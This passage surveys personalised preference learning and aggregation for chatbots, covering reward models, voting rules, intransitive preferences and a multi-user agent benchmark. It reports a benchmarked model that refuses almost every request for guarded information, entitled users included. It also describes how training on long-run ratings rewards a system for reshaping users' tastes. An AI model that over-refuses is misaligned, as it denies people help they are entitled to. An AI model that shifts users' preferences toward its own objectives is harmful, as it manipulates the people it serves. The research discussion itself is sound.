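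A conditioned model can also pool users by accident. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested variational preference learning, in which an encoder turns a user's choices into a vector. The test used simulated users with different tastes in pets, and the researchers created an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair. With the smaller language model, Llama 3.2 3B, the encoder gave the two users vectors of opposite sign. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it gave them practically the same distribution, so the vector carried no information about what either one liked.

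On harder data, users from two or four taste groups also merged into a single cluster. The researchers suggest this happens because long texts are difficult to compress into a vector and the reward network can predict many choices well enough from the prompt and answer alone. Their method made the merging less common by adding a penalty that pushes users with opposite tastes towards opposite vectors. Without such a penalty, a developer could collect more choices from each user and still be running a pooled model.

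### Disagreement among people who share a context

The Borda theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues applies to any hidden context, including differences among people who share the same user context. A conditioned model therefore still runs a Borda count within each group of people who share a context, instead of one across the whole population.

Suppose that a chatbot has two groups of 100 users, and the model knows which group each user belongs to:

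| Group | Prefer direct answers | Prefer caveats | Pooled model gives | Group-conditioned model gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | Caveats | Direct answers |
| B | 20 | 80 | Caveats | Caveats |

The pooled model gives 110 of the 200 users the answers they prefer, and the conditioned model gives 150 of them the answers they prefer. But the 30 people in group A who like caveats get them only under the pooled model, and the 20 people in group B who like direct answers don't get them under either model. Conditioning on a group can therefore make some people worse off even if the model predicts the group's preferences perfectly.

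Conditioning can also make the model more confident about a hidden minority. In the college admissions example, suppose the user context includes family income, but 10% of the applicants listed as well-off have lost that income since they filled in the form. They gain 10 from seeing the paragraph on the Pell Grant, and the other 90% lose 1. Showing it is still slightly better on average, with a net effect of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. But the model scores showing it 2.2 lower than leaving it out, compared with 1.4 lower for the whole population, because the students who need it are a smaller share of the applicants listed as well-off.

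### The trade-off between bias and variance

Smaller groups contain less disagreement but provide less data. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Sharing one model among people with different tastes causes bias, an error that remains even with unlimited data. Fitting a separate model to each person's few choices causes variance, because the result depends heavily on which choices that person happened to make.

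The first method uses shared features with personal weights. If a language model represents an answer with 2,000 numbers and there are 1,000 users, separate linear models would need 2,000 weights per person, or 2 million in total. If everyone shares 10 features, the model needs 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 numbers to compute the features and 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 personal weights, for a total of 30,000, or 30 per person.

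Park and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be for a user than that user's best policy. One part of the limit comes from errors in the shared features and shrinks mainly with the total number of comparisons across users. Another comes from errors in the user's personal weights and shrinks only with the number of comparisons from that user. A similar guarantee holds for a new user whose reward model uses features learned from other users.

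They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce a user's loss below roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from that user. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons, which must come from the user even though other people can supply the features.

These guarantees assume that some weighting of the shared features fits each person's true preferences, which rules out the rare taste in the earlier example. They also assume that raters' weights vary in every direction. If none of the raters care about humour, their choices contain no information about which answers are funny, so the model can't learn the feature that a new user who loves jokes would need.

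The second method sorts users into clusters and trains one policy per cluster. Its guarantee includes a bias term for how much each user's choices differ from those of the whole cluster. This term doesn't shrink as users make more comparisons. Using more clusters can reduce it, but each cluster then has less data.

Apart from the bias, the upper bound on the loss shrinks with roughly the fourth root of the number of comparisons per user, so halving it takes about 16 times as many comparisons per user. Park and colleagues attribute this slower rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible way of sorting users into clusters. Clustering may therefore do better in practice than the bound, but a better proof would not remove the bias.

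### How varied the users have to be

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies user diversity in a system that keeps learning from a fixed set of users. In each round, a user asks a question and chooses among the system's answers, and the system then refits the shared features and personal weights. Regret is the total value users would lose if the system always gave them the answer it currently scores highest instead of their true favourite.

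Kang's condition requires that users' weights together cover every direction in the features where an error could change some user's best answer. If it holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, and the system can achieve this without deliberately trying unfamiliar answers. If it fails, then by the theorem, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. Logarithmic growth has no upper limit, but it is slow, since the logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

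The claim that diversity is sufficient has better support than the claim that it is necessary. Kang also assumes that each user's favourite answer leads the next best by a fixed margin and that the possible models form a closed and bounded set. Under these assumptions, the diversity condition seems to hold automatically. An error in the features that affects none of the users' choices doesn't change their scores either, so it can't change their favourite answers. If this is right, the lower bound doesn't apply to any case the assumptions allow. Kang's guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset doesn't use the diversity condition either.

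The experiments don't settle the question, because they use only simulated users and include no case where the condition fails. Diversity matters more clearly for people outside the original set, such as the new user who loves jokes, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

### A lottery within each context

Since some users will always share a context, developers could choose how to combine their preferences instead of leaving this to the loss function. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) proposes first using the user context to narrow the comparison to people the system can't tell apart, then using a maximal lottery to settle their remaining disagreements. Heymann assumes that each person has definite preferences, so choices within a context look random only because different people made them.

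The method adapts a procedure from Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*. It starts with an urn full of balls, each labelled with one of the possible answers, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw two balls at random and ask a random person which of the two answers they prefer.
2. Give that answer, change the label on the losing ball to match the winner, and put both balls back.
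3. Once in a while, put a random label on a random ball, so that no answer disappears for good.

Suppose that in group A, 50 of 100 balls are labelled "direct" and 50 "caveats". If two balls are drawn with replacement, their labels differ half the time. When they differ, "direct" has a 70% chance of gaining a ball and a 30% chance of losing one, so it gains an average of 0.2 balls per round across all rounds. Direct answers gradually take over, except for balls relabelled at random. If majorities form a cycle, several answers stay in the urn. Brandl and Brandt prove that, with enough balls and rare relabelling, the proportions of answers given approach those of a maximal lottery.

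A shorter paper, *Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (2025), replaces the urn with a small neural network that takes the user context and outputs the number of balls for each answer. Heymann tested the network on two simulated groups, and it learned the right lottery for both, including one whose preferences would lead an ordinary reward model not to choose the majority's favourite.

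This choice of rule matters in a group like the five people who ranked three colours, where the Borda count picks red and a maximal lottery picks blue. In group A, both rules pick direct answers because a majority prefers them, so the 30 people who like caveats would never get them. Following a randomly chosen member of the group would give everyone caveats 30% of the time, including the 70 people who prefer direct answers.

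The procedure may also need a lot of data. Brandl and Brandt warn that it can take too many rounds to make bad answers rare, including answers that everyone likes less than some alternative. A narrow context may contain only a few people, who rarely make a choice. A network can make up for the missing data by generalising from similar contexts, but then it is pooling again. Heymann leaves open what generalisation should mean here.

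A developer might settle for an approximate maximal lottery. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) defines an ε-maximal lottery as one that wins at least ½ − ε of comparisons against any other distribution. With ε = 0.02, no other distribution could win more than 52% of comparisons against it.

### Is this only statistics?

One could object that filling gaps with other people's data is ordinary statistics and involves no value judgement. A doctor waiting for a patient's test results relies on figures for similar patients without treating those figures as votes. The estimate is about one person, can be right or wrong about that person, and usually improves with more data.

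Shrinking each user's estimate toward the population average helps most users, but not all of them. In the earlier table, the mixture after five comparisons has an average squared error of 0.8. For a user whose taste differs from the population average by d, the expected squared error is 0.16 + 0.64d². It is 0.16 for a perfectly average person and about 2.7 for someone with d = 2. If d is more than about 2.4, it exceeds 4, the expected squared error from using only the user's own five choices. If tastes follow a bell curve, this applies to about one person in 70. A developer who minimises the average error is choosing to accept worse estimates for these people in exchange for better ones for almost everyone else, which is probably the right choice for a writing assistant.

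The choice of rater population also determines which users have to correct the system. With an average of +0.5, the user who likes careful answers needs more than ten comparisons to get them, and the user who likes direct answers needs none. If developers had recruited raters with an average of −0.5, the user who likes direct answers would have to supply the comparisons instead. People who use the system only a few times a year may never supply enough data to move it away from the pooled default, even though the default's influence would fade with more data. Developers could report how many comparisons a user with unusual tastes must make before the answers change.

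The objection fails for people who always share the same context. In group A, the model can't match the preferences of all 100 people with one set of scores, and more data will only make the estimate of the 70–30 split more precise. Ranking direct answers first therefore means choosing between the two sides.

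## Conflicting criteria and changing preferences within one user

Even with unlimited data, a conditioned model ranks the answers in a single order for each user. This assumes that the user has such an order. Suppose that someone scores three answers from 1 to 3 on accuracy, brevity and tone, and prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
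| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. The criteria give the same rankings as the three people in the earlier majority cycle, so this user's choices form the same cycle. No scores r(x, y, u) can match those choices, however much information about the user the model has.

### Arrow's conditions for criteria

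The proof of Arrow's theorem works the same way whether the rankings come from people or from criteria. With criteria, unanimity means the user prefers an answer that is better on every criterion. Independence means the preference between two answers depends only on how each criterion ranks those two. A dictator is a criterion that always prevails. The two-of-three rule meets every condition except transitivity.

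Researchers have applied this idea to AI benchmarks and to individual minds. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats a benchmark's metrics as voters and looks for restrictions on their rankings, such as single-peakedness, that rule out cycles. Rankings of answers that differ only in length would be single-peaked if the accuracy metric scored long answers highest, brevity short ones and tone medium ones. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) restate the conditions of Arrow's theorem in terms of the social influences that shape one person's choices. They find the theorem less shocking here than in politics, because everyone knows that people don't always act rationally.

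The condition against dictators is also much less compelling here, because a criterion has no interests that a decision could neglect. Someone asking about a drug dose may want accuracy to settle every comparison, with brevity and tone only breaking ties. The resulting ranking is transitive and violates only the dictator condition. Leibo and colleagues call a person a kind of fanatic if one influence rules them in all situations, but it is often sensible to let one criterion decide a single type of question.

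### Weighing criteria on a common scale

A person can often compare the sizes of gains and losses, which a group of voters can't easily do. If the user in the example cares twice as much about accuracy as about brevity or tone, the totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, and the cycle disappears. Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that adding up scores this way always produces a transitive ranking. Reward models with shared features and personal weights assume that every user combines scores this way.

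People may instead compare two options one criterion at a time and then add up the differences. Tversky proves that with three or more criteria, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if each difference counts in proportion to its size. Suppose the user weights the criteria equally, but a difference of 2 counts only √2 ≈ 1.41 times as much as a difference of 1. A then beats B by 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59, and B beats C and C beats A by the same amount, so the user's preferences form a cycle even though the user considers every score.

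Leibo and colleagues doubt that a person's conflicting criteria share a common scale. In their example, a person belongs both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club that favours smoky varieties. The group's rules don't rank whiskies, so Leibo and colleagues see no way to combine the two views in one set of numbers without knowing the context. However, scores of 10 for no whisky, 2 for a smoky one and 1 for a mild one would fit someone who usually abstains. The example is better evidence that a person's weights change with the company they are in than that they have no weights at any given moment.

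### Tversky's experiments

Tversky tested whether reliable preference cycles could be produced at all, not how common they are. He started from a plausible rule in which an employer hires the applicant with the higher intelligence score if two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one. If three applicants score 100, 103 and 106 and have six, four and two years of experience, the employer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

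The first experiment used five gambles, across which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Cards showed the chance as part of a disc, without numbers, so small differences in chance were hard to see. Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance when comparing the two extremes. These eight then chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions.

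One student chose the gamble with the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of choices between the two extremes. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and the violations of transitivity were statistically significant for five in Tversky's test. When he explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

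The cycles depended on how far apart the options were. In a separate test with 36 students, 13 showed the expected pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances differed more and 8 when the prizes differed less.

In the second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky used another screening test to select 15 of 36 students, then tailored the profiles to the size of difference each student seemed to ignore. The students' choices formed a cycle in 30.7% of all sets of three applicants, compared with the 19.9% expected if people with transitive preferences chose inconsistently.

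### Cycles or changing rankings?

A person's choices can form a cycle even if their ranking is transitive on every occasion. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who meets a student on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and always picks the place closest to where she has just taught. Her rankings on the three days are A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Over many weeks, she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Majority voting among three people with these rankings would produce the same cycle.

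Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If someone ranks A above B on 90% of occasions and B above C on 90%, both must hold on at least 80%, and on those occasions A is also above C. A person who picks A over C only 70% of the time can't be following a transitive ranking on every occasion. In general:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

By this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants violated transitivity significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with updated prizes and two new sets of gambles. Only one student violated transitivity significantly, in two of the three sets.

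But passing the test doesn't prove that someone has a ranking. A person who follows a cyclic rule and makes the opposite choice a third of the time by mistake would produce the same percentages as the academic. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a model with intransitive preferences might also fit their data.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, returned to Tversky's criterion, which uses only majority choices, to reanalyse his data and later replications. They found many people with predictable cycles and many who seemed to decide on the prize or the chance alone. The two sides therefore disagree largely about what counts as an intransitive preference. For a reward model, Tversky's criterion matters first, because one set of scores can't fit a cycle in someone's majority choices, whatever caused it. The remedy depends on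 the cause, since adding the day of the week to the user context would fix the predictions for the academic but not for someone who follows a cyclic rule.

Cycles can also be common when researchers choose the options carefully. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) designed lotteries whose chances of paying more than one another form a cycle. Take three lotteries with equally likely prizes of 2, 4 or 9, of 1, 6 or 8, and of 3, 5 or 7. The first pays more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, each with probability 5/9. In the experiment, cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered whether random variation in transitive preferences could explain them. Because these lotteries and Tversky's gambles were built to produce cycles, we can't infer from them how often a user's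 preferences among chatbot answers form cycles.

### When another option changes the choice

A person's preference between two options can also depend on a third. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which an irrelevant extra option reverses a preference, and Butler and Pogrebna found that choices changed systematically when they expanded or reduced the set of lotteries. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't represent this, because it ranks any two answers the same way whatever else the user sees.

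How options are presented may also affect people's preferences. Tversky argued that people are more likely to judge each option as a whole when they see one at a time, and to compare feature by feature when the features are shown side by side. Raters usually compare two answers, while a user often reads only one. Some cycles in comparison data might therefore come from the comparison itself and have little to do with how satisfied a user would be with any single answer.

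### Preferences that change over time

Even a user with a coherent ranking today may have had a different one last month. Suppose a user preferred detailed answers in 40 comparisons four weeks ago and short ones in 10 comparisons this week. If all choices count equally, 80% of the evidence favours detailed answers. If each choice loses half its weight every week, the 40 old choices count as 2.5, and the share falls to 20%. With a half-life of four weeks, it is 67%. A developer can choose the half-life that best predicts the next choice, but doing so favours what the user wants at the moment, which may differ from what they would want after thinking about it. For example, a student might choose finished solutions every evening, then wish before the exam that the chatbot had explained more.

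The system can also change the preferences it is learning. Suppose a user now values a month of detailed answers at 3 and a month of short ones at 2, but after a month of short answers would get used to them and value another month at 5. Over two months, short answers are worth 2 + 5 = 7 if each month is valued by the user's preferences at the time, compared with 6 for detailed answers. By the user's present preferences, two months of short answers are worth only 4. Training a policy to maximise ratings over two months would therefore reward changing the user's taste, while training it to maximise the score of each answer separately would not.

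A system can also change a user's preferences without any incentive to do so. According to Leibo and colleagues, people often come to like what they are used to, as someone brought up on folk music may come to prefer it. If a system wrongly guesses that a new user likes short answers, the user may get used to them and make later choices that seem to confirm the guess. To tell whether a system is learning preferences or creating them, developers could randomly assign different styles to new users and check whether their tastes drift towards the style they received.

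Gârbacea uses the term "preference laundering" for a system encoding its own objectives in users' preferences. The opposite danger is that a system serves people's present tastes so well that they never encounter a reason to change them. Gârbacea replies that pooled models influence people too, and cites a study in which nearly 70% more essays were neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of a language model. The study is evidence of the opinions people express in writing, which may differ from the ones they hold. It also doesn't settle whether a personalised system should serve a user's earlier or later preferences.

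### Splitting a user into contexts

These conflicts may come from describing the user too coarsely, in which case conditioning on context can resolve them where the context is easy to observe. The academic has one ranking on Mondays and another on Fridays, so a model given the day can fit both. But each split leaves less data per context. If a user has made 60 comparisons and the system distinguishes three kinds of task, two levels of urgency, and work from leisure, there are 12 contexts with an average of 5 comparisons each. With the earlier shrinkage formula and c = 20, the user's own choices would get a weight of 75% without the split and 20% in a context with 5 comparisons. The model can share data between a user's contexts, but then choices made in one context again influence the scores in another.

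Sometimes the criterion a person applies depends on which options they are comparing. Leibo and colleagues describe someone choosing a holiday who prefers the beach to the mountains for health, the mountains to a cultural trip for adventure, and the cultural trip to the beach for intellectual curiosity. A model could predict all three choices by treating each pair as a separate context, but it would then be predicting comparisons instead of scoring options, and its predictions would not determine where to go when all three are available.

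Several contexts can also apply at once. A nurse who asks about her own child's fever might want a technical answer, as she would at work, or a reassuring one, as a parent. The error bound by Pitis and colleagues covers the risk of inferring the wrong context, but it assumes that there is a right one. If the nurse is undecided, better inference won't resolve the conflict, and either she or the developer has to choose which context to use.

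### Asking users to work out their own view

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, let the user decide, with help from a language model. Their system works as follows:

1. It shows the user a few varied examples of behaviour, and the user explains what is good or bad about each.
2. The language model suggests which features the user seems to rely on, and others the user might consider. The user responds, and starts again if their view has changed.
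3. The system asks about an example on which its own prediction is least certain.
4. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new examples.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent gathering apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. In the second, 9 people decided what a self-driving car should do when someone would be harmed either way. Blair and colleagues compared their system with a version that collected explanations but had no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples per person:

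| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

The reflective system needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. It did best on respect, where people disagreed more. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. Both networks did better than the reflective system on the car dilemmas, though they had five times as many examples. The dialogues took about 16 and 18 minutes on average, which is long for someone who wants a quick answer.

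Reflection may not remove cycles or other conflicts within a person's preferences, and the studies didn't test whether it does. When one of Tversky's students was shown that his choices were intransitive, he said he must have made a mistake. After Tversky explained the rule behind those choices, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reflection, because the dialogue gave the language model more information too. Participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, and several had changed their definition of respect in response to the system's suggestions. Part of the higher accuracy may therefore come from people adopting the system's way of describing the problem. Asking them to label the same examples before the dialogue and again some weeks later would show how much the dialogue changed their judgments and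 whether the change lasted.

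## When one output must serve several people

The argument for conditioning depends on each person being able to receive a separate answer. That is impossible when a team's assistant must carry out one plan, when several people sign the same document, or when a household takes one holiday together. A conditioned model still scores each option for each person, but a rule has to combine those scores to choose one option.

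### Why scores from different people are hard to compare

Suppose Maya and Tom are writing a letter together and have to choose between two openings, A and B. In repeated comparisons, Maya picks A 90% of the time and Tom picks B 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two options' scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. Maya's scores therefore put A ahead by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and Tom's put B ahead by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Adding their scores puts A ahead by 1.35.

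But Tom may care more about the opening than Maya does. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses a version of the formula with a separate term for consistency:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(v(A) − v(B)))

Here v is how much a person values each option, and β is how reliably their choices follow those values. From choices alone, we can infer only the product of β and the difference in value. If β is 1 for Maya, she values A 2.2 more than B. If Tom reads quickly and often picks the wrong opening by mistake, his β might be 0.25. He would then value B about 3.4 more than A, and B would have the higher total value across the two of them. Asking Tom to compare the two openings again would make the 70% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't separate his consistency from his values.

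Shrinkage towards the population average can also distort the total when the model has seen few of Tom's choices. If most people prefer A, his predicted scores may favour A even if he doesn't, and the total will include that error.

### Adding scores and protecting the worst-off

Suppose that a household of three is choosing a holiday and, for now, that a point means the same for everyone:

| Plan | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
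|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

Adding the scores selects plan A, although it is the worst plan for two of the three people. A rule that prioritizes the worst-off person selects B, because nobody gets less than 4 under that plan. A majority vote selects C, because persons 2 and 3 prefer it to A and B.

Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the worst-off. With n people and scores r₁ to rₙ, a plan's combined score is

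(1/α) · log((1/n) Σ exp(α rᵢ))

As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. The more negative α is, the more the lowest score matters, until only the minimum counts. (A positive α favours plans that somebody loves.) For the household, the results are:

| α | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 4.00 | 4.33 | A |
| −0.1 | 4.03 | 4.00 | 4.29 | C |
| −1 | 2.41 | 4.00 | 3.86 | B |

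So a developer can select any of the three plans by changing one number, and the household's choices don't determine what that number should be.

Shirali and colleagues argue for the average. A person's choices determine their scores only up to an added constant, so a model that gave persons 2 and 3 ten more points for every plan would predict the same choices. With those extra points, the lowest scores would be 10 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, and the rule that helps the worst-off would switch from B to A. Nash welfare, which multiplies the three people's scores, would switch from C to A. If the scores are added instead, every plan gains 20 points and A stays first. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak technical conditions, only affine rules (weighted sums plus a constant) give the same order for all scores that fit the data. They favour equal weights because counting some people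 more than others would need a strong justification.

This is a good reason not to apply the worst-off rule directly to a reward model's output. Helping the worst-off may still be right, but somebody has to define what counts as being equally well off. Averaging can also go wrong, because the proof assumes that the same choice formula, with the same consistency, holds for everyone. If person 1's scores are large only because person 1 chooses very consistently, they might have to be halved, to 5, 2 and 1.5. The totals would then be 9 for A, 10 for B and 11.5 for C, and A would drop from first place to last.

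### Rescaling each person's scores

The result of Shirali and colleagues covers rules that combine only the scores people give the plan being judged. They note that it doesn't apply to the Borda count, which also uses scores for other options. Other rules use those scores too, and some of them remove differences in scale.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, study a rule that rescales each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, before adding them up. Person 1's scores become 1 for A, 0.14 for B and 0 for C. The household totals are 1 for A, 1.48 for B and 2 for C. Shifting or stretching anyone's original scores wouldn't change these numbers, so it no longer matters how consistent person 1 is, as long as that consistency is the same for all plans.

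The result depends on which options set the ends of the scale. Peitler and Schlag give an example with five kindergarten children. In one outcome, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If these two outcomes set the scale, the extra toy is worth a full point to each of the four healthy children, and letting the fifth child die wins by 4 points to 1. Peitler and Schlag then add outcomes that are conceivable but not on offer, in which one of the other children dies instead. The extra toy is worth almost nothing on this wider scale, and if it counts for 0.001 points, saving the fifth child wins by about 5 points to 4.

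Each way of setting the scale provably follows from its own list of conditions. Both lists require the combined preference to be rational, respect unanimity and treat people alike. Setting the scale from only the available options keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives but lets the order of two options change when others become available. Using all conceivable options prevents such changes but weakens independence, a familiar way around Arrow's theorem.

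For a chatbot, the set of conceivable answers has no clear limit, so a developer has to decide which ones to include. Rescaling also gives everyone the same range, however much is at stake for them. When a household plans its meals, someone with a dangerous allergy and someone who mildly dislikes onions would each have their worst meal set to 0 and their best to 1. Peitler and Schlag derive their utilities from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and a 14% chance of A with an 86% chance of C, B is worth 0.14 on that person's scale. This avoids treating how consistently someone chooses an answer as a measure of how strongly they prefer it, but raters comparing chatbot answers don't usually choose between gambles.

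Park and colleagues also mention Nash's bargaining solution, which multiplies together each person's gain over their own worst option. For the household, A and C both get 0, because each is somebody's worst plan, and B wins with 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Rescaling one person's scores multiplies every product by the same amount, so the order doesn't depend on anyone's scale. In effect, each person can veto their own worst plan. That seems reasonable for a holiday, but the rule can't choose between Maya and Tom's two openings, because each of them would veto one.

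### Discouraging exaggeration

Adding scores also rewards people for appearing certain. If Maya knows how the system works and picks A 99% of the time instead of 90%, her score gap rises from 2.20 to 4.60, and Tom would have to fake even more certainty to win.

Park and colleagues give an example in which people state their preferences as percentages. One person's true view of two answers is 60–40, and everyone else's is 20–80. The rule takes the lowest percentage anyone gives each answer, 20 and 40, and rescales them to total 100, giving 33–67. If the first person claims 87–13 instead, the lowest percentages become 20 and 13, and the result is about 60–40, which is what that person wanted.

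Their remedy, based on a well-known auction design, charges each person for the harm their report does to the others. Suppose that three people give the first answer 60%, 20% and 20%, and the rule picks the percentage with the smallest total squared distance from the reports, which is the average, 33%. Without the first person, the result would have been 20%. The table shows what the first person loses by telling the truth and by claiming 100%:

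| Report | Result | Squared distance from the person's true view | Charge for moving the others' result | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (true) | 33% | 711 | 356 | 1,067 |
| 100% | 47% | 178 | 1,422 | 1,600 |

Exaggerating gets the first person a better result, but they are charged more than the improvement is worth to them. Park and colleagues prove that with such charges, no one can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

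They suggest that a government could collect the charges as a tax, or that a company could adjust what it pays its raters. A family or a team of colleagues seems less likely to accept them. The method also still relies on a comparison between people, now of money instead of scores, because it assumes that everyone dislikes paying a unit of money as much as being a unit of distance from their preferred result. If the first person is rich and barely notices the charge, they can again gain by exaggerating.

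### Juries of rater models

Voting avoids scales by using only rankings. A conditioned model can supply the votes, so people don't have to judge every new answer.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version for detecting toxic comments. A model learns to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a comment. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system draws many juries of this make-up from the dataset, averages the predicted ratings within each one and takes the median of the averages. Averaging still assumes that people use the rating scale in the same way.

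Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members found among the dataset's raters. This changed the verdict on 14% of comments, which shows that the choice of jury matters but not that the new verdicts were better. Modelling raters individually reduced the average error in predicting each person's rating to 0.62 points on the rating scale, from 1.05 with a pooled model. It also reduced the error in predicting the average rating from 0.41 to 0.27.

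Freedman's pipeline applies the idea to a language model's answers. Each juror is a conditioned reward model with shared features and personal weights. The language model writes several candidate answers, every juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Multiplying a juror's weights by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, so a very consistent person has no more influence than an inconsistent one. But the rankings also discard strength of preference. In the household, the vote selects C (as would a maximal lottery), although person 1 loses 7 points compared with A and the others gain only 3 each.

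Freedman tested the pipeline with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who gave different weights to six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority. Juries of 30 chose among answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from the same century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On marriage, the Borda count and a rule that counts pairwise victories most often selected one answer, while instant runoff and a count of first places most often selected another.

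The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. Even the most frequent instant-runoff winner on marriage won with only 41% of 200 randomly drawn mixed juries. Freedman set the values of each century by hand, so the experiment doesn't show what people in the 16th century would have chosen. But it fits what one would expect from the theory, which is that the voting rule matters most when the voters differ most. A household can put all its members on the jury, but someone has to choose the jurors for a public chatbot.

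People's values also change, so a jury can go out of date. Freedman proposes keeping the shared features, regularly fitting personal weights for new people, and dropping jurors who joined more than a fixed number of rounds ago. Keeping jurors for more rounds makes the jury larger but its views older. If the population's values shift by at most δ per round, a jury drawn from the last five rounds is out of date by at most 2δ on average. The method works only if the shared features can still represent the new values.

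### Assistants with several users

All these rules take each person's preferences as given. An assistant that talks to several people also has to keep track of who wants what, who may know what and whose instructions take priority. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 language models do this. They describe the task as choosing the action a that maximises

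Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a)

where Uᵢ(a) is the value of the action to user i and wᵢ is the weight that user receives. The assistant may choose only from permitted actions. It may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone senior, and it may not reveal information to people without permission to see it.

The benchmark, Muses-Bench, consists of three tasks set in a fictional organisation:

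- **Conflicting instructions.** The assistant decides which requests to accept and carries them out. A chief executive might want to stop developing a product that an engineer wants to continue.
- **Access to information.** The assistant guards something confidential, such as a salary database. It has to help authorised users and refuse others, some of whom falsely claim to have permission.
- **Meetings.** The assistant finds a time that suits everyone who has to attend, asking for their availability where necessary.

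The table gives results for six of the models, on scales from 0 to 100. The selection score penalises the assistant for wrongly accepting or refusing requests.

| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
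| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Conflicts between users' requests made nearly all models worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they weren't. A high privacy score can be misleading, because a model can protect information by refusing almost everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever revealed anything to the wrong person, but it also didn't answer many people who were entitled to an answer. Some models also did worse in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

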